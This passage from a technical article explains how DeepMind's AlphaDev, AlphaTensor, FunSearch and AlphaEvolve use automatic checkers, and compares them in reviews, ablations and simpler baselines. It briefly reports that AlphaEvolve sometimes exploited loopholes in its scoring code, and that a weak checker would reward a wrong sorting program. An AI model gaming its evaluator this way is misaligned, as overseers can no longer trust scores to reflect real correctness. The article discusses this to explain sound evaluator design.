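| VarInt | 27 | 31 | 97,184 | 295,358 |

The team measured latency by counting processor clock cycles. If each figure covers one batch of 10,000 inputs, VarSort5 takes about 31 cycles per list, compared with 33 for the human program. The improvement of nearly 6% is well outside the margin of error. VarInt improved far more, to about three times the speed of the human version.

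AlphaDev's 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers is the shortest possible with the team's set of instructions. A brute-force search through roughly $10^{32}$ possible programs, with shortcuts to skip hopeless ones, took more than three days to prove this. The same search is infeasible for four or more numbers, so AlphaDev's programs for those cases are only the shortest it found.

Some of the longer routines also have a new structure. The human VarSort4 checks the length of the list and then calls a separate network for two, three or four numbers. If there are more than two numbers, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified routine that only puts that number in its place.

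### Gains in the LLVM library

Mankowitz and colleagues report that their routines made LLVM's sorting function up to 70% faster for lists of five numbers and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The speedup is much smaller for long lists because the routines handle only the short sorts, which are a small part of the work.

These headline figures summarise tests on three processors and three types of number. For lists of five numbers, sorting time fell by between 59% and 79%. For lists of 262,144, results ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower, and the slowdown was for numbers with decimal fractions on an Intel processor.

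According to Kutenin, who worked at Google and advised the AlphaDev team, most of the gain on short lists came from replacing the old library code, which was full of branches, with code that has none, rather than from AlphaDev's shorter programs. He says the instruction saved by the swap move is unlikely to show up in benchmarks at all, because the processor can carry it out alongside others.

The results for four numbers support Kutenin's explanation. AlphaDev's routine was the same length as the standard sorting network, but the library's time for sorting lists of four still fell by 57% to 75%. LLVM could therefore have had much of the speed-up years earlier by adopting known sorting networks. The 70% speed-up is relative to the library's previous code, while the saving of one instruction in 18 is relative to the best human-designed program.

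Kutenin also describes a human-designed change to how the function splits long lists, which roughly halved the time to sort random whole numbers. For long lists, that is a much larger gain than AlphaDev's.

### Exhaustive and sampled tests

The checker for fixed-length sorts can catch every error. A program that can only copy and compare numbers performs the same steps on 3, 1, 2 as on 300, 5, 70, because both lists have the same relative order. Testing every possible ordering, including ties, is therefore enough. Three numbers have 13 orderings: six with no ties, six with two equal numbers and one with all three equal. Four numbers have 75 and five have 541, so a computer can try them all.

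The number of tests needed grows quickly, reaching 545,835 for eight numbers. A classic sorting network for eight numbers needs only 256, because a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. But Mankowitz and colleagues showed that this rule fails for assembly programs, which can use conditional moves more freely than a network can.

Their counterexample is a program of 26 instructions that correctly sorts every list of four 0s and 1s but, given 4, 3, 2, 1, returns 2, 2, 3, 4. It is two instructions shorter than the best correct program AlphaDev found, so a checker that used only 0s and 1s would have scored it as a new record. A search for short programs would be likely to find and keep such a program. The team then proved that testing with only 0s and 1s is reliable if programs obey certain limits on conditional moves. They used that test to look for programs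 that sort longer lists, and a modified AlphaDev saved three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

The checker for VarInt is much weaker. VarInt splits a number into groups of seven bits and adds an eighth bit to each group to show whether another group follows. The number 300, for example, becomes the two bytes 10101100 and 00000010. To decode the number, a program removes the first bit of each byte and joins the remaining groups in reverse order.

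AlphaDev's reward tested the VarInt decoding routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. The routine handles up to five bytes, enough for any of about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers. Unlike sorting, decoding depends on the values themselves and not just on their order, so success on 80 inputs does not guarantee success on the rest. Mankowitz and colleagues report no errors in the VarInt program, but of the four routines with latencies in the results table, it has both the largest speed-up and the weakest check on correctness.

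Hashing, which turns data into short codes so that programs can find it quickly, is even harder to check. Many hash functions are acceptable, and a good one is fast and rarely gives two items the same code. Testing a function against a finite list of right answers cannot show whether it meets that standard on all data. Mankowitz and Michi report that AlphaDev nevertheless found a hashing routine that was 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released it in an open-source library.

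### Human review before adoption

Before submitting the sorting routines to LLVM, the AlphaDev team translated them from assembly into C++. To sort five numbers, they chose a 43-instruction program over a 42-instruction one because the longer program gave more efficient C++ code.

LLVM's reviewers discussed the code publicly for about ten weeks. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Klauser (2022) noticed poor benchmark results for lists of four and asked why the new code applied only to integers. The team later extended it to floating-point numbers.

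Several of the other questions were about comparison functions, which programmers can supply to LLVM's sorting function to decide which of two items comes first. In the same discussion, O'Dwyer (2022) found that the new code copied these functions unnecessarily and asked why an existing test had not caught the problem.

Dionne (2022) asked whether the code would slow down sorts whose comparison rule takes a long time to run. The AlphaDev team had already said it was fairly certain some such sorts would be slower, because code without branches makes more comparisons on average. In its own tests on a more complicated data type, lists of four and five items had taken about 14% longer to sort on an ARM processor. Dionne suggested using the new routines only with simple comparison rules, and approved the code in April 2022 after the team made that change. The code entered the library two days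 later, 14 months before the paper appeared.

AlphaDev's reward covered none of these problems. It measured whether a program sorted numbers correctly and quickly, but the library also has to sort other types of data under rules that its users write. The reviewers also improved the library's own tests, which now check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A test of order alone would accept 2, 2, 3, 4 as a sorted version of 4, 3, 2, 1.

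### The code since 2022

The swap move was still in LLVM's library in May 2026. The routine for three numbers uses it once and the routine for five uses it three times, which accounts for the savings of one and three instructions. The routine for four is an ordinary sorting network with five comparisons. The library uses these three routines only to sort plain numbers into ascending or descending order, and uses older code with branches for everything else.

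The code around these routines has changed more. In August 2024 Klauser simplified how the library chooses between the two versions. Kornienko (2024) reported in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* that this made sorting 5% to 25% slower on the short lists that mattered in production, but 1.3 to 2 times faster on lists of more than 5,000 items. LLVM's maintainers withdrew the change in September and restored it in October. Klauser (2024) explained that the change also fixed an earlier slowdown on larger inputs.

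## AlphaEvolve and automatic evaluators

DeepMind trained AlphaDev's network from scratch to write short assembly programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, starts with language models that can already write code, and its users write a checker for each problem.

Two earlier DeepMind systems led up to it: AlphaTensor, which worked on matrix multiplication, and FunSearch.

### AlphaTensor and the multiplication game

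A matrix is a grid of numbers. When a computer multiplies two 2×2 matrices by the school method, each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products, which makes 8 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that 7 are enough if the computer multiplies sums of entries instead of single entries. Two of Strassen's seven products are

$$m_3 = a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}), \qquad m_5 = (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

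Adding them gives the top right entry of the answer, because the unwanted term $a_{11}b_{22}$ cancels:

$$m_3 + m_5 = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$$

Two products for one entry is no saving in itself, but the method uses both of them again in other entries.

The entries of a 2×2 matrix can themselves be matrices, so a 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 8 × 8 = 64 multiplications with the school method and 7 × 7 = 49 with Strassen's method, applied first to the blocks and then to each product of two blocks.

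Any method of this kind is a list of $R$ products. For product number $r$, the coefficients $u^{(r)}$ and $v^{(r)}$ specify which entries of the two matrices to add up before multiplying, and $w^{(r)}$ specifies which entries of the answer the product goes into. The method is correct exactly when, for every $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)}_i\, v^{(r)}_j\, w^{(r)}_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i b_j \text{ belongs in } c_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

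Each 4×4 matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations to satisfy. Of these, 64 have a right-hand side of 1.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such a list into a single-player game. The starting position is the table of 1s and 0s on the right-hand side. On each move, the player chooses the coefficients of one product and subtracts its contribution from the table. The game ends when every number in the table is zero, which means the moves form a correct method. The player loses one point per move, so the method with the fewest multiplications gets the best score.

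AlphaTensor played this game with AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search. For most sizes of interest, each step had more than $10^{12}$ possible moves, so it considered only a sample of them. The team also trained the network on five million artificial puzzles. Such puzzles are easy to make, even though they are hard to solve, because a computer can pick the coefficients at random and calculate the table they produce.

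For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not beat 49 multiplications for that size, but it did improve some others, such as cutting the number for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only a few whole-number coefficients, such as those from −2 to 2, to keep the arithmetic exact, and they acknowledge that this restriction may have ruled out better methods.

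AlphaTensor's team also added measured running time to the reward. The system then found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on the chip used for timing, but methods tuned for one type of chip did less well on another.

### FunSearch and the priority function

For the cap set problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of FunSearch's program themselves. The program built a set one list at a time, always adding the highest-priority list that did not complete a forbidden triple. The language model rewrote only the function that assigned the priorities, so every set was valid, and its score was its size. Each prompt showed the model two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and the model wrote the next version.

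Only 4 of 140 runs found the record set of 512 lists, but FunSearch was more consistent on other problems. One was online bin packing, in which a program must put each item into a container as it arrives, without knowing what will come next. A common rule is to choose the fullest container that still has room. On a test with 100,000 items, that rule exceeded the theoretical minimum number of containers by 3.79%, while FunSearch's rule exceeded it by 0.03%. FunSearch's rule chooses a nearly full container only if the item fits tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill.

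Romera-Paredes and colleagues list three conditions for a suitable problem. The checker must be fast, the score must reflect small improvements instead of just pass or fail, and the program must have a separate part to rewrite. They gave theorem proving as an example of an unsuitable problem, because they saw no clear way to give partial credit for an unfinished proof.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

FunSearch could rewrite 10 to 20 lines of code, and its checker had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that its system can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language, and that its checker can run for hours on many chips at once. With stronger language models, the system needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions.

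Before a run, the user writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The user also supplies a starting program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program to improve from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
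2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes some existing lines and gives new lines to replace them.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program.
5. The evaluation function scores the result.
6. The new program goes into the database with its score, and later rounds can build on it.

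In the 2025 experiments, a fast Gemini model wrote many of the edits, and a slower, more capable one occasionally wrote better ones. The database favors high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety of others, because a weaker program may contain an idea that a later edit can use. Novikov and colleagues found that tracking several scores often helped even when they cared about only one. They suspect this is because programs that do well by different standards give the language model more varied examples.

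Scoring one program can take about 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange the tests in stages. A new program first runs on small, easy cases and moves on to harder ones only if it does well. A program that crashes on a tiny example therefore never reaches the tests that take the most computing.

Users can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. Part of the score is then the model's judgment instead of a measured outcome. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimized AlphaEvolve for this kind of grading, and that its main limitation is the need for an automatic evaluator.

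Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve does not train its language models during the search. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds, but they did not do so in these experiments. Their results are therefore evidence of what a language model can find with a checker's help, and only indirect evidence of what it could learn from one.

### Evolving a search program

AlphaEvolve's programs often search for a mathematical object instead of constructing one directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) attributes this choice to the time it takes to call a language model. While a model writes one program, a computer can try a huge number of small changes to an object such as a graph. If each call produced only one graph, simple trial and error might do better. But if the call produces a search program, that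 program can examine millions of graphs without further calls.

Each search program gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Its score is the quality of the best object it produces. Programs that succeed early in a run tend to make large changes, and later ones tend to make fine adjustments, so several quite different programs often contribute to the final object.

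The search programs can be hard to interpret, but nobody has to understand or trust them to rely on the result, because the checker tests the object itself.

### From 49 multiplications to 48

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve started with a standard numerical method, which begins with random coefficients and gradually adjusts them to reduce the errors in the equations. AlphaEvolve then improved this method over 15 rounds of edits. Among other changes, it added random noise to help the search explore and a penalty for coefficients far from any multiple of 0.5.

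For each matrix size, AlphaEvolve scored a search program by the smallest number of multiplications it reached and the share of random starts that reached that number. The share lets AlphaEvolve detect a better search program even before it sets a record.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Numbers it works for |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | any |
| Strassen's method applied twice (1969) | 49 | any |
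| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | arithmetic modulo 2 only |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | complex numbers, including real numbers |

Complex numbers may include $i$, the square root of −1. Earlier methods could multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications, but only AlphaEvolve's also works when the entries are themselves matrices. It can therefore be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, and the saving grows with size. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, which can be split into a 4×4 grid of blocks six times over, the number of multiplications falls from $49^6$ to $48^6$, or by about 12%. This does not necessarily save time, since the count ignores additions and a complex multiplication takes more work than a real one. Researchers have since questioned the result's significance and improved on it.

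The numerical search produces coefficients such as 0.4999998, which satisfy the equations only approximately. This does not prove that a method exists, because for some tables of this kind, approximate solutions can come as close as you like even though there is no exact solution with the same number of products.

The evaluation function therefore rounds every coefficient (or its real and imaginary parts, if it is complex) to the nearest integer or half-integer before testing the method. A computer can multiply such numbers without rounding error, because the product of three of them is always a multiple of one eighth. Each of the 4,096 equations then either holds exactly or fails. If they all hold, and the checking code has no bug, the method is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

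*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses a similar safeguard on a more theoretical problem, rechecking the final result in exact fractions.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It improved on the best known method for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two. In one of those two, multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix, AlphaEvolve needed 108 multiplications and the record was 104. Rounding may explain this failure. It can make the checker reject a good method whose coefficients are not integers or half-integers, and the mathematician who set the record had raised the possibility that the solution needs irrational coefficients.

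### More than 50 mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases, improved on it in about 20%, and did worse in about 5%. Many of the constructions it matched may already be optimal.

AlphaEvolve also improved a result on the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, it raised the record from 592 to 593. A computer can verify such an arrangement by checking the distance between every pair of outer spheres (175,528 pairs for 593 spheres). This proves that 593 spheres fit but doesn't rule out 594.

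The gains varied in size. In one problem about packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, the side of the outer hexagon shrank from 4.000 to 3.942. In a problem that Paul Erdős posed in the 1950s, the best known bound fell only from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

The 20% figure applies to a selected group of problems, not to mathematics in general. Each required finding an object that a computer could score. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised the team on how to formulate them.

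### Deployments at Google

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems, where no exact algebraic check was available. Novikov and colleagues describe four cases.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result | Check during the search | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity | simulator using past workloads | tests on newer workloads, then measurements across all data centers |
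| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster on average; training time down 1% | running time on Google's AI chips | tests on matrix sizes not used in the search |
| Attention code for a language model | 32% faster | running time, and correct output on random inputs | human experts confirmed the code for all possible inputs |
| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | unnecessary bits removed | chip area and power use | formal requirements for verification, and review by chip designers |

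The scheduling rule is short enough to state in full. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the scheduler favors machines with higher scores. If a job would take half of both, the score is −3. If it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore avoids using up one resource while the other sits idle, which is how data centers waste capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the launch announcement, the rule had already been in use for over a year.

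The scheduling rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. Similarly, AlphaEvolve could change how the matrix multiplication code divides a large multiplication into smaller pieces, but not the calculation itself. Because the designers had already ruled out wrong answers in both cases, measuring performance was enough.

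The attention code had no such protection. Attention is the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other, and AlphaEvolve edited low-level, compiler-generated code for it. An edit could easily have changed the output in a way that random tests missed, so human experts had to confirm the final version.

The chip circuit is the least impressive of the four results. AlphaEvolve's simplification was correct, and Google adopted it for an upcoming chip, but other software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement.

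### The study of 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published a larger study covering 67 problems, some of them already solved. They wanted to test AlphaEvolve on a wide range of mathematics and report both its successes and its failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for most of the problems, improved on it for several and fell short on others. They say they usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem.

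"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" mostly uses AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for one good object, such as the best packing of 11 shapes. It also describes a "generalizer mode", in which AlphaEvolve writes a program meant to work for a problem of any size. The evaluation function can test only some sizes, so a high score doesn't prove that the program works for all of them.

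Their work on Kakeya sets shows how they dealt with this gap. Take a three-dimensional grid with $p$ points along each side, where $p$ is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the challenge is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

$$\frac{1}{4}p^3 + \frac{7}{8}p^2 - \frac{1}{8}$$

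points whenever $p$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For $p = 5$, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The result is only slightly better than the previous one.

AlphaEvolve had scored the construction on a range of primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then derived formulas for the sizes of such sets and wrote proofs that the formulas hold in general. The mathematicians compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, another Google system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The corresponding proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

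Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises smoothly as an object improves. In one of their problems, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss, and the search was faster when the score used the distances between cylinders instead. They also had more success when they ran AlphaEvolve on many related problems, such as packings of different shapes. Expert hints often helped too. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring code.

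They think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had found because combining standard ideas in the right way took too much work. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and that human experts could probably have matched some of its improvements with conventional methods. On this account, AlphaEvolve's advantage over mathematicians in these cases was mainly that it could try many more combinations.

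### Applications and general release in 2026

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve made a central operation in one encryption scheme 2.5 times as fast, cutting its running time from 10 to 4 milliseconds. Two operations in another scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

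For the first scheme, the evaluation function encrypted random inputs, ran the new code on them, decrypted the results and compared them with the correct answers. If they matched, it scored the code by its speed on real chips. The largest gain came from removing a conversion between number formats, which is safe only because the values at that point always lie between 0 and 255. A programmer reviews the best code before it enters the library. Gorantala and colleagues say that a program that automatically checks whether the old and new code are equivalent could reduce this work, but that building one is an unsolved research problem.

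Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that AlphaEvolve also improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through electricity grids. The share of cases in which the network found a workable plan rose from 14% to over 88%.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026, after a private preview that began in December 2025. Customers must still provide a starting program and an evaluator (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

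Writing an evaluator can involve deciding what matters most. The retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to reduce the error in its forecasts of customer demand by more than 5%. The evaluator's score combined accuracy over 7 and 28 days and heavily penalised forecasts that were too low, because the company wanted to avoid running out of stock. A retailer more worried about unsold goods would need a different score, and AlphaEvolve would probably produce a different program.

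Writing an evaluator can also take much longer than the few hours that Georgiev and colleagues report for setting up a typical problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the rewards. The two accounts are compatible because a first version may take only hours to write, but its gaps often show up only when AlphaEvolve starts producing results.

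## Experiments on what the outcome signal contributed

AlphaZero, AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve all combined an outcome signal with other things that could explain their success, such as tree search, large amounts of computation and, in AlphaEvolve, language models trained on human writing. Several research teams have run experiments that change one of these factors and keep the rest as similar as possible.

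### Human games against self-play

AlphaGo Zero had a better network and different training from the version that beat Lee Sedol. To measure how much the network's design mattered, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

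The next experiment kept the design fixed and changed the training. One network learned from self-play, while an identical one learned from human games to predict the expert's move and the winner. The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of moves correctly on test games, better than any earlier program. It also remained better than the self-play network at predicting who would win professional games. But when the two played each other, both using search, the self-play version was ahead within 24 hours of training. The paper plots both players' ratings but doesn't give a number for the human-trained player's.

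So one network can predict expert moves better than another and still win fewer games. In the earlier AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues (2016) described self-play training as adjusting the policy toward winning games rather than predictive accuracy.

This comparison does not isolate the win/loss signal, however, because both networks learned their value estimates from the results of games. One network learned from human games and its policy copied the human moves, while the other learned from self-play and its policy copied the choices of its search. Self-play also let the program try moves no human would choose and learn from what happened, whereas human records show the results only of moves that people thought worth playing. The experiment therefore shows that the whole self-play loop, including its search, beats imitation.

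The published ratings come from a tournament with the larger AlphaGo Zero network, which trained for 40 days.

| Player | Training | Uses search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | self-play | no | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | human games, then self-play | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | human games, then self-play | yes | 3,739 |
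| AlphaGo Master | human games, then self-play | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | self-play | yes | 5,185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating fell by 2,130 points, which made it slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The rating gap understates what search contributed, because the network had learned its moves from search during training.

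Comparing AlphaGo Master with AlphaGo Zero is the closest test of whether starting from human games limits a program's strength. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-designed inputs. Its Elo rating was 327 points lower, which may be due to either difference. Yet Master had already beaten top professionals, so starting from human games did not keep it at human level once it trained on outcomes. This is encouraging for language models, which start from human text.

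### AlphaDev against random changes

Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether AlphaDev needed a trained network, or whether a good correctness test and a lot of computing would have been enough. They built AlphaDev-S, which had the same instructions, rules for excluding bad programs and correctness test, but searched by making random changes, such as adding an instruction or swapping two. It usually kept the new program if the change improved a score that combined correctness with program length.

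The comparison was reasonably fair to AlphaDev-S. The team tuned it specifically for sorting, tried three ways of scoring partly correct programs, and gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev had.

| Task | AlphaDev, from scratch | AlphaDev-S, from scratch | AlphaDev-S, from a near-optimal program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3, 4 or 5 numbers (no branches) | found its best programs | found no correct program | matched AlphaDev in less time |
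| Sort up to 3, 4 or 5 numbers (branches) | found the fastest programs | found no correct program | found slower programs than AlphaDev |

In the worst case, AlphaDev explored 12 million programs and AlphaDev-S explored 31 trillion, about 2.6 million times as many. That ratio exaggerates AlphaDev's advantage, because AlphaDev-S's random changes take far less computation than AlphaDev's neural network and tree search. But AlphaDev-S still failed when starting from scratch with at least equal resources, so the correctness test alone was not enough.

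The researchers think AlphaDev-S explored too narrowly. When they mapped the programs each method had tried for lists of up to five numbers, those from AlphaDev-S clustered around its starting point, while AlphaDev had moved from incorrect programs into a separate region of correct ones. They attribute this difference to AlphaDev's value estimate, which can favor an unfinished program that is likely to lead to a good one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the value estimate.

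For sorts without branches, a near-optimal human program made up for AlphaDev-S's lack of a trained network. For sorts with branches, the comparison is less clean because the two systems had different rewards. AlphaDev's reward used measured running time, but AlphaDev-S could optimize only for length, and the team timed its correct programs afterwards. For lists of up to four or five numbers, a program's length was not a reliable guide to its speed, so AlphaDev-S was optimizing a poor proxy for speed.

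AlphaDev-S used program length because timing a program after every random change would have taken too long. AlphaDev avoided this problem by using a learned estimate of running time. Learning therefore sped up the search and also made a better outcome signal practical.

### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on AlphaEvolve, removing one part at a time and comparing the five reduced versions with the full system.

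| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | the language model always received the original program, never an improved one | matrix multiplication, kissing numbers |
| No context | prompts left out background on the problem | matrix multiplication, kissing numbers |
| Small model only | one small language model replaced the mix of small and large ones | matrix multiplication |
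| No full-file evolution | AlphaEvolve could edit only the function that measures errors in a candidate solution | matrix multiplication |
| No evolved prompts | the language model no longer helped to write its own instructions | matrix multiplication |

They ran each version three times with different random seeds, and the full system did best on both tasks. They concluded that every part made a significant difference, but they published only graphs, without numbers for the size of each effect.

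All of these versions kept the evaluator. Even the version without evolution scored every program, so it could pick the best one at the end. The test therefore measures the gain from building on earlier programs, which is only part of what the scores contribute.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that this gain can be small. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One method asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, showing the model three earlier programs chosen at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for language models.

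The method that worked in rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. But on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, it fitted only 438 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so these results do not directly contradict AlphaEvolve's ablations. They suggest that on many such problems, the checker is useful mainly for picking the best of many attempts, and that using its scores to choose which programs to improve adds little.

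*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems, including ShinkaEvolve but not AlphaEvolve. About 30% of the lines of code these systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted. Each run lasted 100 steps, but the best program was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program.

The researchers also took programs from the middle of a run and tuned the numbers in them with a standard method, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score from the whole run. Simple tuning could have achieved most of what the later steps did. But the runs lasted only 100 steps, compared with AlphaEvolve's thousands of samples, so longer searches may behave differently.

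### Stronger models and a one-line hint

The language model is AlphaEvolve's main source of prior knowledge. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the best published result, but it still cost less. The total cost was a few dollars.

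On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. More attempts could therefore make up for a weaker model on the easy problem, but apparently not on the hard one. Runs that sometimes called a cheaper model could do better than runs that used only the expensive one, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions were more varied.

The harder problem concerned Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a square grid with $q$ points on each side, in a finite number system where lines wrap around at the edges. Every point in the grid must have a line through it that lies entirely in the set, except possibly for the point itself. The goal is to leave as many grid points as possible out of the set.

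When $q$ is the square of a prime number, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about $q \log q$. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but told AlphaEvolve that a set of the better size was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and it eventually matched the known result in several ways. For $q = 101^2 = 10{,}201$, ignoring constant factors, $q \log q$ is about 94,000 points and $q^{3/2}$ is about 1,030,000.

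The hint gave the size of the set but not a way to construct it. It may have led the language model to recall the published construction, or to abandon a weaker type of construction instead of refining it. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and the researchers do not report how often they repeated it. In either case, the evaluator could have scored the better sets from the start. A checker can confirm a good answer once the search produces it, but may not help the search find it.

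Hints also mattered in other systems. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem three times with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice, and three times with a prompt that only described the task. It reached the best known packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of the three without it. The same advice made both of the simpler methods worse, possibly because its writers designed it to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

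*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI for improving computer systems, describes a search that stalled with a general prompt but improved again after researchers suggested specific algorithms. On one task, the search got stuck because the starting program was too simple. On another, a simple starting program led to better results than a strong one, because the strong one limited exploration. Starting from near-optimal programs may also have limited AlphaDev-S's exploration on the sorts with branches.

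### Expert work on problems and evaluators

The way an expert formulates a problem can matter more than the search method. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a constant in an inequality. AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by adjusting a few coefficients in a formula that mathematicians had already chosen. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow more coefficients and avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

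Most of AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication results came from a simple starting program, but for some matrix sizes the researchers got further by adding their own ideas to that program. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They observed this without running a controlled test, and experts may have picked more suitable problems.

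*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* best shows how much work this involves. The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, an average of over 200 each. An AI assistant drafted the problem statement, starting program and evaluator, so the mathematicians did not have to write the code themselves. They still revised these drafts repeatedly and rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. One mathematician ran a series of short experiments, changing the set-up each time, before starting runs that lasted several days.

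Many of the revisions concerned the score. In one problem, the aim was to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counted only the cuts gave AlphaEvolve no sign that it was getting close to a better solution. The mathematician asked for partial scores, so that a six-cut solution that was close to needing only five would score 5.1. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing solutions that missed some edges, with a high penalty for each. The mathematician knew that cutting 99% of the edges was a very different problem from cutting all of them, so the penalty had to be high enough that complete solutions scored better than incomplete ones.

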